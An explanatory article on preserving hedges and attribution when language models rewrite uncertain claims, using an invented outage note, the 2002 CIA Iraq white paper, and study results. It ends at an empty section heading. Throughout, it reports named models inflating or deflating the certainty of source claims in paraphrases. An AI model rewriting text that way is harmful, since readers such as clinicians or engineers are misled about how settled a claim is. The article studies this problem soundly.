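# Keeping hedges and attribution when language models rewrite uncertain claims

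## What do hedges and attributions tell a reader?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A user gives the model a prompt, which usually contains an instruction ("make this shorter", "explain this to a customer") and often some text to work on. When the user wants the same thing said differently, the text they supply is the source text and the output is a rewrite, which may be a paraphrase, a simplification, a summary or a change of style.

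A hedge is wording that limits an author's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "suspects", or a note that nobody has confirmed it yet. Attribution is wording that identifies whose claim it is. Together, they express an epistemic stance: who is committed to the claim, how firmly, and whether the author presents it as confirmed, unconfirmed or disputed. People who act on a text need the stance as well as the claim. An engineer who reads that a release caused an outage will probably reverse the release, while one who reads that a colleague suspects it did may check the logs first.

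Suppose someone at an online shop writes this note after such an outage (the shop and everyone in it are invented):

> Checkout failed for 43 minutes after the 14:02 release. Priya Shah's team suspects the release exhausted the database connections; this is not confirmed. The database vendor disputes it. I am convinced we should stop Friday releases.

### The four parts of a claim

Each claim in the note has a proposition (the bare content), a holder (the person or group committed to it), a degree of firmness, and a status.

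| Proposition | Who holds it | How firmly | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout failed for 43 minutes after the 14:02 release | The author of the note | Fully, with no hedge | Presented as confirmed fact |
| The release exhausted the database connections | Priya Shah's team | Tentatively ("suspects") | Unconfirmed; the vendor disputes it |
| The team's explanation is wrong, or at least unproven | The database vendor | Unclear ("disputes") | In dispute with the team |
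| We should stop Friday releases | The author of the note | Very firmly ("convinced") | A recommendation, so there is nothing to confirm |

The author writes that checkout failed *after* the release, which gives the order of events without taking a side on the cause. "Disputes" is vaguer than "denies", since a vendor can dispute an explanation by calling it false or by calling the evidence weak. Unlike the other sentences, the last one expresses a position, meaning the side an author takes on a question, and the author holds it without doubt.

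The breakdown adapts one from the study of event factuality, the branch of linguistics concerned with whether a text presents an event as a fact, a possibility or something that did not happen. Saurí and Pustejovsky (2012), in *Are You Sure That This Happened?*, describe a commitment as having four components: an event *e*, a factuality value *f*, a source *s* who assigns the value, and a time *t*. ("Source" here means a person or group, and has nothing to do with the source text.) All the commitments about one event make up its factuality profile, a set of triples ⟨*s*, *t*, *f*⟩. If "disputes" means "denies", the profile of the exhausted connections is

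{⟨Shah's team, *t*₁, probable⟩, ⟨vendor, *t*₂, certainly not⟩, ⟨author, *t*₃, uncommitted⟩}.

The profile shows a dispute as a clash between values, but it has no place for "This is not confirmed." Deleting that sentence from the note would leave the profile unchanged, because "suspects" already leaves the author uncommitted. However, the reader would no longer be told that the suspicion has not yet passed whatever check would settle it. Status is treated as a separate part because Shah's team could be 95% sure of the claim and it would still be unconfirmed.

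The time component also matters because people change their minds and finish their checks, though Saurí and Pustejovsky leave it out of their algorithm. "Not confirmed" describes a claim's status when the author wrote the note, and a rewrite made a month later still has to report that status as of the note's date.

### Wording for how firmly

The term "hedge" comes from the linguist George Lakoff (1973), who applied it in *Hedges* to words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He was thinking mainly of membership in categories. For example, it is true that a penguin is sort of a bird, but false that a robin is sort of a bird, because a robin is unquestionably a bird. He discussed hedged assertions only near the end, where he passed on Robin Lakoff's observation that "I suppose that Harry is coming" is one. Later work has focused on this second use. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence,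 Precision, and Politeness*, counts as a hedge any expression that indicates a lack of commitment to the truth of a proposition, or a wish not to express that commitment categorically.

The two uses change different parts of a claim. Adding "about" to "Checkout failed for 43 minutes" makes the proposition less exact, while adding "probably" keeps the same proposition but lowers the writer's commitment to it. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, call words like "about" approximators and phrases like "I think" plausibility shields. They call wording that strengthens commitment, such as "I am certain", boosters, and "I am convinced" in the note is a booster.

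Certainty is continuous, but linguists commonly find that speakers divide it into three steps, which Saurí and Pustejovsky adopt: certain, probable ("probably", "likely") and possible ("possibly", "may", "might", "could"). Each step has a positive and a negative version, and a further value covers someone who does not know or does not commit. The value of a statement containing a modal verb such as "may" also depends on the surrounding words. In "Koenig suspects that Freidin may have left", the departure is possible according to Koenig. In "Koenig denies that Freidin may have left", Koenig is certain that it did not happen. So a rewriter who changes the note's sentence to "Shah's team suspects the release *may* have exhausted the connections" has weakened it, even though "suspects" is still there.

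It is hard to tell how much certainty "suspects" expresses. Saurí and Pustejovsky treat it as marking an event as probable, but four years earlier, in *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*, Saurí (2008) glossed "Danielle suspects that Betina left" as meaning that Danielle considers the departure just a possibility. A rewriter who replaces the verb with "thinks it likely" or "thinks it possible" therefore chooses a reading that Shah's team did not, so keeping the verb is usually safest.

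Other sentences mention a proposition without anyone claiming it. *Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024), a study of how uncertainty passes from articles into their summaries, lists investigation ("We examined the role of NF-Kappa B in protein activation") and condition ("If it rains, we'll stay in") as types of uncertainty alongside plain "may". If the note had read "Shah's team is examining whether the release exhausted the connections", readers would have learned that the question was under investigation, but not that anyone suspected the release.

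Hyland gives three reasons why writers hedge. Hedges make a claim more precise. "X may cause Y" states what is known, where "X causes Y" would overstate it. Hedges also protect a writer who may turn out to be wrong, and they leave readers room to judge for themselves, which is a form of respect. Hyland warns that these functions overlap and that it is often impossible to find a single motive behind a hedge. An editor who cuts a hedge as mere politeness may therefore also cut information about how certain the claim is. "Suspects" may well shield Shah's team from embarrassment, but it is also the note's only indication of how far their diagnosis has got.

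Hyland counted 14.6 hedges per thousand words in 56 research articles from eight disciplines. He also found hedges almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks in the same fields. Textbook authors mostly present claims that their field has already accepted, so this difference doesn't justify dropping hedges just because the new readers are less expert. Rewriting the incident note for the sales department changes who reads the claims but not how well established they are.

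### Verbs that presuppose truth

Some verbs commit the writer to the truth of what follows them. Kiparsky and Kiparsky (1970) named these verbs factive in *Fact*. Someone who says "I regret that it is raining" presupposes that it is raining, whereas someone who says "I suppose that it is raining" does not. The usual test is negation, because a presupposition survives it: "John doesn't regret that the door is closed" still presupposes that the door is closed. The paper's non-factive verbs include "claim", "allege", "assume" and "believe".

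In reported claims two parties are involved, the writer and the person the writer is reporting, and a single verb sets the commitment of both. Here are some of the values that Saurí and Pustejovsky assign, applied to the outage:

| "The team … that the release exhausted the connections" | The writer's commitment | The team's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| knows | Certain that it did | Certain that it did |
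| says | None | Certain that it did |
| supposes | None | Thinks it probable |
| denies | None | Certain that it did not |
| pretends | Certain that it did not | Certain that it did, outwardly |

Replacing "suspects" with "knows" makes the team sound surer than they were. It also puts the note's author, who had stayed neutral, on the team's side against the vendor.

"Found" and "suggests" are the pair that comes up most often in reports of research and incidents. "The team found that the release exhausted the connections" normally reads like "the team discovered", and the writer appears to accept the result. "The team's analysis suggests that it did" leaves the matter open. The distinction is less sharp than textbook examples imply. Saurí's guidelines class "find out" and "discover" as verbs of knowledge, but plain "find" as a verb of belief and opinion. In *Are there factive predicates?*,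 Degen and Tonhauser ran six experiments on 20 predicates, including "know", "discover", "say" and "suggest", and found little support for dividing them categorically into factive and non-factive. Even "know" can fail to guarantee truth. In one example they discuss, everyone *knew* stress caused ulcers until two Australian doctors proved that bacteria did. It seems better to treat these verbs as committing the writer more or less strongly, and to distrust any method that sorts them with a fixed list.

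### Wording for who holds the claim

Attribution can be exact or vague. Zhou and colleagues separate phrases that cite a source ("Wikipedia says") from those that leave it unspecified ("They said"). Kolagar and Zarcone give the example "Some note that…", a construction that linguists call a weasel. An example from Saurí's guidelines is vaguer still: "Iraq is believed to have the ability to deliver chemical weapons in artillery shells." The reader can only guess that the people who believe this are experts of some sort.

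In a rewrite of the note, "Priya Shah's team suspects" could become "engineers suspect" or "it is thought that". Both versions keep a hedge, but the reader no longer knows whom to ask. The phrase could also become "the data suggest". Hyland found that scientists and engineers favour verbs such as "suggest" and "indicate", which combine easily with inanimate subjects and leave the researcher unmentioned, while "suspect" and "believe" convey more personal conjecture. That convention is harmless where there are data to point to, but the incident note contains no data, so "the data suggest" would present the team's hunch as evidence.

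Attributions can also be nested. In "the engineer says the vendor suspects a network fault", the reader has the writer's word for what the engineer said, but only the engineer's word for what the vendor suspects. Saurí gives a real example in which Intel said that a customer had discovered two flaws in one of its chips. According to Intel, as the writer reports it, the customer is certain of the flaws. But the writer has not confirmed that the customer discovered anything, so without Intel as a source, the customer's view is unspecified. Shortening the report to "A customer discovered two flaws" makes the writer vouch for both the flaws and the discovery.

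The sources in a chain of attribution may disagree. Saurí and Pustejovsky give the example "Nelles said that Germany has been pretending for long that nuclear power is safe". According to Germany, nuclear power is safe. Nelles holds that it is not, and the writer does not commit to either view. A rewrite that loses track of one name can attribute an opinion to someone who was arguing against it.

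### Truth, calibration and faithfulness

*FactBank 1.0* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009) is a collection of 208 news documents in which annotators marked how factual each event was. Under Saurí's guidelines, annotators had to ignore what they knew about the world and treat every source as equally reliable. They had to treat "Experts say China is not able to contain bird flu" and "China says it is able to contain bird flu" the same way, whatever they thought of the experts or of China, and record what each party was committed to. A faithful rewriter has the same job, which people often confuse with two others.

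*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models shift the certainty of a text. It uses the term "epistemic faithfulness" for preserving the degree of certainty with which a source makes its claims. The paper treats expressed certainty as separate from whether a claim is true and from calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its record. If a well-calibrated model attaches 70% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 700 of them are right.

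"Faithful" has a competing sense in this field. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call an answer faithful when its hedges match the model's own uncertainty. They sample several answers to the same question and measure the model's confidence *C* in an assertion as the share of samples that do not contradict it. An assertion's decisiveness *D* is how certain it sounds, on a scale where "possible" covers confidence from 0.4 to 0.55 and "very likely" from 0.8 to 0.9. An answer's score is 1 minus the average gap |*D* − *C*| over its assertions.

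That standard suits a model answering a question from what it has learned, but not one rewriting someone else's claim. Suppose a model is asked what probably caused the outage, and it names the release in 85 samples out of 100 and contradicts that answer in the rest. "Very likely" would then accurately describe the model's own confidence. In a rewrite of the note, the same words would replace the opinion of Shah's team with the model's.

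A rewrite can be unfaithful even if its claim turns out to be true. Suppose the model turns the note into "The 14:02 release exhausted the database connections and took checkout down for 43 minutes", and two weeks later the logs prove exactly that. The rewrite was still unfaithful, because at the time the team only suspected this, the vendor disputed it, and the note's author had not asserted it. Anyone who relied on the rewrite would have stopped looking for other causes without good reason. Now suppose the logs point to an expired certificate instead. "Priya Shah's team suspects the release, which is not confirmed, and the vendor disputes it" is still a faithful rewrite of that part of the note. It is also still a true report of who thought what, although the suspicion was mistaken.

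Belem and colleagues give the example of a radiology report that described increased empty space behind a patient's breastbone as possibly due to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, among other diagnoses. When asked to paraphrase the report, the model Qwen3 8B attributed the space to the disease outright. The patient may well have had the disease, but a clinician reading the paraphrase would not have learned that the radiologist was considering other diagnoses.

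## What does a failed rewrite look like?

The radiology paraphrase made one error, which was to present a possible cause as the definite one. A rewrite of the incident note could go wrong in more places because the note reports what three parties think. Someone who wants it restyled will probably ask for "a version for customers" without mentioning that the certainty should stay the same. Here are fictional rewrites for three audiences, each in an unfaithful and a faithful version.

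| Audience | Unfaithful | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Sorry about the checkout problems. Our 14:02 update used up the database connections and took checkout down for 43 minutes. | Sorry about the checkout problems. Checkout was down for 43 minutes after our 14:02 update. We have not confirmed the cause. |
| Executives | Root cause identified: the 14:02 release exhausted our database connections and took checkout down for 43 minutes. We may wish to consider stopping Friday releases. | Root cause not confirmed. Checkout failed for 43 minutes after the 14:02 release. Priya Shah's team suspects the release exhausted our database connections; the vendor disputes it. I am convinced we should stop Friday releases. |
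| Engineers | Checkout down 43 min because of the 14:02 release. DB vendor found it exhausted the connections. No more Friday releases. | Checkout down 43 min after the 14:02 release. Priya Shah's team suspects it exhausted the DB connections; unconfirmed, vendor disputes it. I'm convinced we should stop Friday releases. |

The faithful customer version leaves out the team's suspicion, the vendor's objection and the recommendation about Fridays. A rewriter can drop a claim together with its qualifiers if the audience has no use for it, but cannot keep the claim and drop only the qualifiers. The customer version also avoids "we are investigating the cause", a natural line for such a notice, because the note mentions no investigation. None of the versions refers to "Friday's outage" because the note never gives the day, although the author's dislike of Friday releases makes Friday a good guess.

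The faithful version for executives is ten words longer than the unfaithful one (35 words instead of 25). The unfaithful version for engineers also turns a recommendation into an order in its last sentence.

### Nine errors, one at a time

Failed rewrites often combine several errors, as these do. Each wrong version in the next table contains one main error, and the third column shows which of the claim's four parts changed.

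| Error | Wrong | What changed | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge deleted | According to one of our teams, the update used up the database connections. | Firmness: the team now sounds certain | One of our teams suspects the update used up the database connections. |
| Stronger verb | Priya Shah's team found that the release exhausted our database connections. | Firmness: the team sounds certain and the writer seems to agree | Priya Shah's team suspects that the release exhausted our database connections. |
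| Sequence turned into cause | Checkout down 43 min because of the 14:02 release. | Proposition: the order of events became a cause | Checkout down 43 min after the 14:02 release. |
| Status changed | Root cause identified: Priya Shah's team suspects exhausted DB connections. | Status: unconfirmed became confirmed | Root cause not confirmed: Priya Shah's team suspects exhausted DB connections. |
| Attribution lost | The release may have exhausted our database connections. | Holder: the suspicion is now the writer's own | Priya Shah's team suspects the release exhausted our database connections. |
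| Misattribution | DB vendor suspects the release exhausted the connections. | Holder: the wrong party | Priya Shah's team suspects the release exhausted the connections. |
| Dispute left out | Priya Shah's team suspects the release, but this is unconfirmed. | Status: a disputed claim looks merely unchecked | Priya Shah's team suspects the release, but this is unconfirmed and the vendor disputes it. |
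| Hedges added to a firm view | We may wish to consider stopping Friday releases. | Firmness: a conviction became a tentative idea | I am convinced we should stop Friday releases. |
| Cause weakened to coincidence | Priya Shah's team saw DB connections run out around the time of the release. | Proposition: a suspected cause became a matter of timing | Priya Shah's team suspects the release made DB connections run out. |

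Deleting a hedge or choosing a stronger verb produces certainty inflation, where the rewrite states a claim more firmly than the source does. Adding hedges to a firm view produces certainty deflation. The two sentences about Friday releases are both eight words long, so the weaker one isn't justified by brevity. It isn't justified by politeness either, because an executive who reads it will think that the author has no strong opinion.

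The wrong version in the "status changed" row still contains "suspects". This can happen when a writer adds a heading to an already careful text. The heading contradicts the sentence under it, and busy readers may read only the heading.

Belem and colleagues print many examples of language models making several of these errors on real texts. One source sentence says that if a birth is a positive life event, the happiness response to having a child "may be strongest" when the parents first experience it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite paraphrased this as "is strongest". It also replaced "If" with "Considering", which presents the condition as a given. In another study, three in four participants "perceived" alcohol advertisements to breach an advertising code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that they "identified" the advertisements as violating it. This suggests that the advertisements did break the code,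 much as "found" would in the incident note, but the original leaves that open.

In one failed rewrite, a correlation became a cause. A paper on ion channels, the pores that let charged particles in and out of cells, reported that changes in how strongly a pore repels water are "correlated with" how the channel activates. It described its proposed mechanism as "consistent with" the experiments showing this. Belem and colleagues asked models to rewrite the finding as a *New York Times* journalist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the pore's water-repelling properties control the channel's behaviour, and called this a discovery "confirmed" by genetic studies, where the paper had claimed only consistency. GPT-5.4 nano, given the same sentence, kept the correlation by writing that the changes in water repellency "track with" the channels' activation.

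Changing the tense of a claim can also turn an expected benefit into an observed one. A study of elderly women with diabetes concluded that vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in its paraphrase that the regimen "significantly reduced" abdominal fat.

A rewrite can also weaken a claim. In an example from Belem and colleagues, the original sentence says longer exercise sessions are "recommended" as a patient's fitness improves. A model changed this to "It is suggested", and changed sessions that should last at least 20 minutes to sessions "ideally lasting 20 minutes or more". A patient could reasonably treat the original as advice and the rewrite as an idea to consider.

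Errors of attribution can be harder to notice because the hedge may survive them. "The release may have exhausted our database connections" is suitably cautious, but it now reads as the view of the note's author, who took no side. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, call the unhedged form of this error "claim laundering", as when a rewriter states as fact something that "Police said". They had language models turn about 2,000 news articles into summaries, and into stories told by an assigned narrator such as a victim, a neighbour or a historian. They counted lost attribution as a distortion even in the stories, where a narrator has good reasons to change much else. They made an exception when the narrator's point of view explained the loss, but contested claims had to stay attributed whoever the narrator was.

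Misattribution credits a claim to the wrong person. In the table, the rewrite credits the suspicion to the vendor, who disputes it. Loose grammar can cause this error. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) discusses a news summary that mentions "US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". If "Brexit" is a second event, the summary is faithful to the article. If it belongs with "comments on", the summary credits Trump with remarks about Brexit that the article does not report. Moving the vendor's objection to the end of a long sentence runs a similar risk, because the reader may not be able to tell which claim the vendor disputes.

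Park and colleagues also describe the opposite of turning sequence into cause, which they call "causal fading". In their example, "Died from the shelling" becomes "there was shelling, and there were deaths". Both events are still there, but the reader no longer learns that one caused the other. The causal claim in the incident note is only a suspicion, but a rewriter who reduces it to timing removes the diagnosis that Shah's team put forward, and engineers need that diagnosis to test it.

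### A false confirmation without a false fact

The most damaging error in rewriting the incident note is probably to present the suspected cause as confirmed. A rewriter can do this just by deleting words. Cutting "Priya Shah's team suspects" leaves "the release exhausted the database connections". If the rewriter also cuts the sentences about confirmation and the vendor, readers will think the cause is settled.

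This makes the error difficult to catch by looking for invented material. The release, the connections and the outage are all in the note, and "the team suspects it" doesn't even contradict "it happened". Koupaee and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a summary is faithful only if the source entails it, meaning that the summary must be true if the source is. The shortened version fails this standard because "The team suspects that the release exhausted the connections" can be true even if the release didn't exhaust them. A checker who finds the right words in the source but overlooks "suspects" will still pass the shortened version.

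Park and colleagues found something similar with missing agents and causes. They audited 1,445 of their stories claim by claim, and 562 contained nothing that contradicted the original article. In 34% of those 562, a model judge (a language model that scores another model's output) still detected a distortion of who did what to whom, or of what caused what. That figure should be treated with some caution, because two judges agreed on such a distortion in only 27 of the 562 stories. The audit did not count lost attributions among these distortions. But a fact checker can miss lost hedges for the same reason it can miss these errors, which is that a deletion leaves no false sentence to find.

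A rewrite can also keep the hedge and still change the claim. One article in the collection reported that a man persuaded his former partner to come to his home and "then allegedly raped her". In a model's retelling, their conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". A search for missing hedges would find nothing wrong because "alleged" is still there, but the retelling no longer attributes the alleged assault to the man.

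### Errors in opposite directions

One sentence can overstate one claim and understate another. "Priya Shah's team saw DB connections run out around the time of the release" understates the team's view of the cause. It also overstates the evidence that the connections ran out, because "saw" presents this as something the team observed, while "suspects" in the note applies to this part of the claim too.

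Belem and colleagues print a rewrite by Qwen3 8B that also weakens one claim and strengthens another. In the source, results "point to the remarkable efficacy" of a system for delivering a cancer drug and "suggest the value" of tumours grown in chicken eggs for testing new therapies. In Qwen3's version, the study "highlights the promising efficacy" of the delivery system and "underscores the utility" of the egg model. Readers of the rewrite will be less impressed by the delivery system and surer that the egg model is useful. Someone rating the certainty of the whole sentence might reasonably report no change, so it is safer to compare the claims separately.

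### The 2002 white paper on Iraq

People also make these errors without language models, and one case is unusually well documented. In October 2002 the CIA published a white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), as the public version of a classified National Intelligence Estimate, which sets out the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), the white paper came out a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force against Iraq. The White House released the estimate's key judgments in July 2003. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints them, so readers can compare the two texts.

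| Classified estimate | Public white paper | What readers lost |
|---|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes | "Iraq has continued" them | The sign that this was a judgment, and whose |
| "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts | "Baghdad hides large portions" of them | The analysts' admission that they could not see everything |
| "Although we have little specific information", Saddam Hussein "probably" has 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents | He "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" | How thin the evidence was |
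| A drone is "probably intended" for biological attack; the US Air Force's intelligence director "does not agree" | "Most analysts believe" the drone "probably is intended" for it | Who disagreed, and why |
| The Energy Department assesses that imported aluminium tubes "probably are not part of" the nuclear programme | "Some believe" the tubes are for conventional weapons | That a whole department, with its own technical experts, was among the doubters |

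The Carnegie Endowment counts five key findings that lost the words "we judge" or "we assess" in the CIA's white paper. The CIA also left out a box that gave confidence levels. In the estimate, the agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, so removing the hedge from that claim exaggerated their confidence less than the missing words might suggest. But they had low confidence in any assessment of whether Saddam would secretly attack the United States or share such weapons with al-Qaeda. Readers of the white paper did not learn this, but they did read that Iraq could deliver biological agents "potentially against the US Homeland", a phrase that was not in the corresponding sentence of the estimate.

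The dissents lost the most in the rewrite. The State Department's intelligence bureau had written that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" that it was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. In the white paper, this became "most analysts assess" that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. That wording acknowledges disagreement but makes it sound as if a few individuals dissented, rather than an entire agency. The white paper's sentence on the drone has more hedging than the estimate's ("most analysts believe" as well as "probably") but is less informative, because it omits the Air Force's explanation that the aircraft's small size strongly suggested a reconnaissance role.

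The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated these differences for its report, *U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The Los Angeles Times reported the findings in *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The committee singled out the deleted admission about "little specific information" on chemical stocks and the missing Air Force footnote. It noted that the public text did not indicate that the agency primarily responsible for analysing drone technology had disagreed. It concluded that removing the caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public", which could not read the more careful classified version. According to a committee aide, neither the CIA's director, George Tenet, nor the official who had overseen the estimate could explain who added the words about the US homeland.

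Intelligence officials told the committee's staff that they removed the "we" in "we judge" and "we assess" "purely for stylistic reasons". They said they expected the public to read the white paper as the view of the whole US government, so "we" no longer seemed appropriate. This may be true, and if so, a style edit changed the certainty of the text. But the editors could have removed "we" and kept a caveat by writing "probably", which is also shorter, as they did elsewhere in the white paper. They changed the estimate's "we assess that Saddam does not yet have nuclear weapons" to "Saddam probably does not yet have" them, and also replaced "we assess" with "probably" in a sentence about chemical warheads.

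In the estimate's sentence on chemical production, the agencies "assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents. In the white paper, "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents, probably including" the same four. This version states renewed production as fact but adds "probably" to the list of agents. Each version has one hedge, so counting hedges would not reveal these opposite changes.

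Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards greater danger. This is slightly overstated, because the Carnegie Endowment lists several omissions that arguably made the white paper less alarming, including a judgment that Iraq had "probably" developed genetically engineered biological agents. However, leaving out a threat is different from keeping it and removing its qualifiers, and a wish to protect secret sources might explain some of those omissions.

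The white paper was also only partly a rewrite of the estimate. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a draft from July 2002, before Congress had insisted on an estimate. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials later merged this draft with declassified parts of the estimate, so some of the differences between the white paper and the estimate may go back to the draft.

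Finally, the estimate was itself a poor guide to Iraq's weapons. *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the committee found the estimate's main judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. A faithful white paper would therefore still have misled readers about what Iraq had, but they would have known that the State Department's intelligence bureau, the Energy Department and the Air Force had each rejected part of the case.

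## How often do models make a claim sound more certain than its source?

The rate depends on the model, the task and how small a change one counts. In the most thorough test so far, Belem and colleagues found that between 12.5% and 75.3% of a model's rewrites sounded more or less certain than the source, and that most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Many of these changes were slight. In the task with the highest rates, only 4.3% to 15.6% of each model's rewrites were clearly more or less certain than the source.

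### The certainty distortion rate

Let *c*(*x*) be how certain a text *x* sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a source text *x*ₒ and a model's rewrite *x*ₘ, the change in certainty is

δ = *c*(*x*ₘ) − *c*(*x*ₒ).

The certainty distortion rate, or CD, is the share of source–rewrite pairs for which δ is not zero. It has an upward part, CD↑ (the share with δ > 0), and a downward part, CD↓ (the share with δ < 0), so that

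CD = CD↑ + CD↓.

Suppose a model rewrites 100 sentences, making 30 more certain and 20 less certain. CD is then 50%, and the ratio of inflation to deflation is 30/20 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 means only that the two errors are equally common. A model that inflates 30 of the 100 sentences and deflates another 30 has a ratio of 1, even though it distorted 60% of them.

Because *c* can't be read directly off a text, Belem and colleagues estimated the sign of δ by comparing the two texts. They showed both to a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, without labelling the original. The judge chose the more confident text and marked the difference as clear or slight, or reported no clear difference. Its choices agreed more closely with the average human rating than a typical human rater's did. They ran each comparison in both orders and counted pairs with contradictory verdicts as unchanged. Slight and clear differences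 both count fully towards CD, so the rate measures how often certainty changes but not by how much.

### Single sentences from science and medicine

The science test used 397 one-sentence findings from research papers in fields such as biology, psychology and computer science. Each model paraphrased every finding and rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist would. The medical test used 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, which the models paraphrased and simplified for patients. Half came from a pool of sentences that an automatic classifier had rated as uncertain, so the sample contains more hedging than ordinary reports. The prompts were short, like those of everyday users, and none mentioned certainty.

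| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: simplify | Inflation-to-deflation ratio (science / radiology) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 / 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 / 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 / 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 / 1.9 |
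| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 / 0.6 |

Every model distorted certainty more often when it wrote for a newspaper than when it paraphrased. The increase was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, at almost 27 percentage points. Claude and Gemini used the style of science journalism, with openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "We find". The request for journalism can't fully explain the distortion, because plain paraphrasing also changed the certainty of at least 37.5% of the findings.

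The radiology rates are much lower, but some of the gap may come from differences in the prompts rather than from models being more careful with medical text. The prompt for paraphrasing science included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, so a model that followed it had to replace words like "may" and "suggests". The radiology paraphrasing prompt had no such instruction, and the simplification prompt included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

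Some radiology errors were still serious. One report said the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", meaning it is at the upper end of the normal range. A model rewrote this as "The heart is a normal size." The paraphrase left out the hedge "appears" and the information that the heart was close to being enlarged.

In both science and radiology, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced in science but inflated certainty three times as often as it deflated it in radiology. Llama 3.3 70B was balanced in science and deflated certainty more often than it inflated it in radiology.

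When Belem and colleagues counted only the differences that the judge called clear, the range for news rewriting fell from 44.3–75.3% to 4.3–15.6% of rewrites. For four of the five models, clear inflation was still 1.4 to 1.8 times as common as clear deflation. Whether a slight change matters depends on the use. Changing "suggests" to "shows" may matter little to a newsletter reader, but it might matter more to a doctor deciding on a further scan.

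The researchers also measured distortion with an older kind of classifier, which was trained on human ratings and scored each text separately. This gave figures in between, with distortion in 25–36% of science paraphrases, 29–42% of news rewrites and 3–13% of radiology outputs. Most models still inflated more often than they deflated. However, by the classifier's scores, Llama 3.3 70B inflated 11.8% of radiology paraphrases and deflated only 1.2%, which contradicts the judge's result. The general tendency to inflate and the higher rates for news look fairly secure, but the exact percentages and Llama's apparent caution in radiology depend on the measure.

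### Hedged and confident sources

An average over all sentences can mislead someone whose text is full of hedges, like the incident note. Belem and colleagues ranked the source sentences by how certain they sounded and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. In science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain sentences and lowered that of only 20–50% of the most certain ones. In radiology, models raised the certainty of 25–30% of the least certain sentences and lowered that of fewer than 16% of the most certain ones. Llama 3.3 70B was again an exception, as it weakened the most certain sentences at least as often as it strengthened the least certain ones.

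Some of this is inevitable, because a sentence that already sounds completely certain can only become less so, and a very tentative one has little room to become more tentative. But these limits don't explain why inflation was more common. The two groups were the same size, so the limits alone should produce about as much deflation in the certain sentences as inflation in the tentative ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also strengthened about 20% of the science sentences that were already among the most certain. For example, Gemini paraphrased "We show that this single meal had an overall and long-lasting impact" as "Our analysis proves that a single meal had a widespread and long-term impact."

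### Larger models

Because the five models in the main test were mostly small and cheap, Belem and colleagues also tested larger GPT, Claude and Gemini models on news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. For each model, they reported how often the certainty of a claim changed and how often it rose. The difference between the two rates is how often it fell.

| Model | News: inflated | News: deflated | Radiology: inflated | Radiology: deflated |
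|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

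In news rewriting, the larger Claude models inflated findings less often than the smaller ones, though Opus 4.7 still inflated almost a third of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash inflated about as often as the smaller Gemini model. The combined rate of inflation and deflation was similar for GPT-5.4 nano (44.3%) and the full GPT-5.4 (46.1%), but the full model inflated fewer findings and deflated more. It made findings sound too cautious twice as often as it made them sound too confident.

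GPT-5.4 was less cautious in radiology, where it overstated certainty almost six times as often as it understated it. So a user can't assume that a larger model will keep the source's level of certainty better, or that a model that errs towards caution in one kind of text will do so in another.

### Five rewrites in a row

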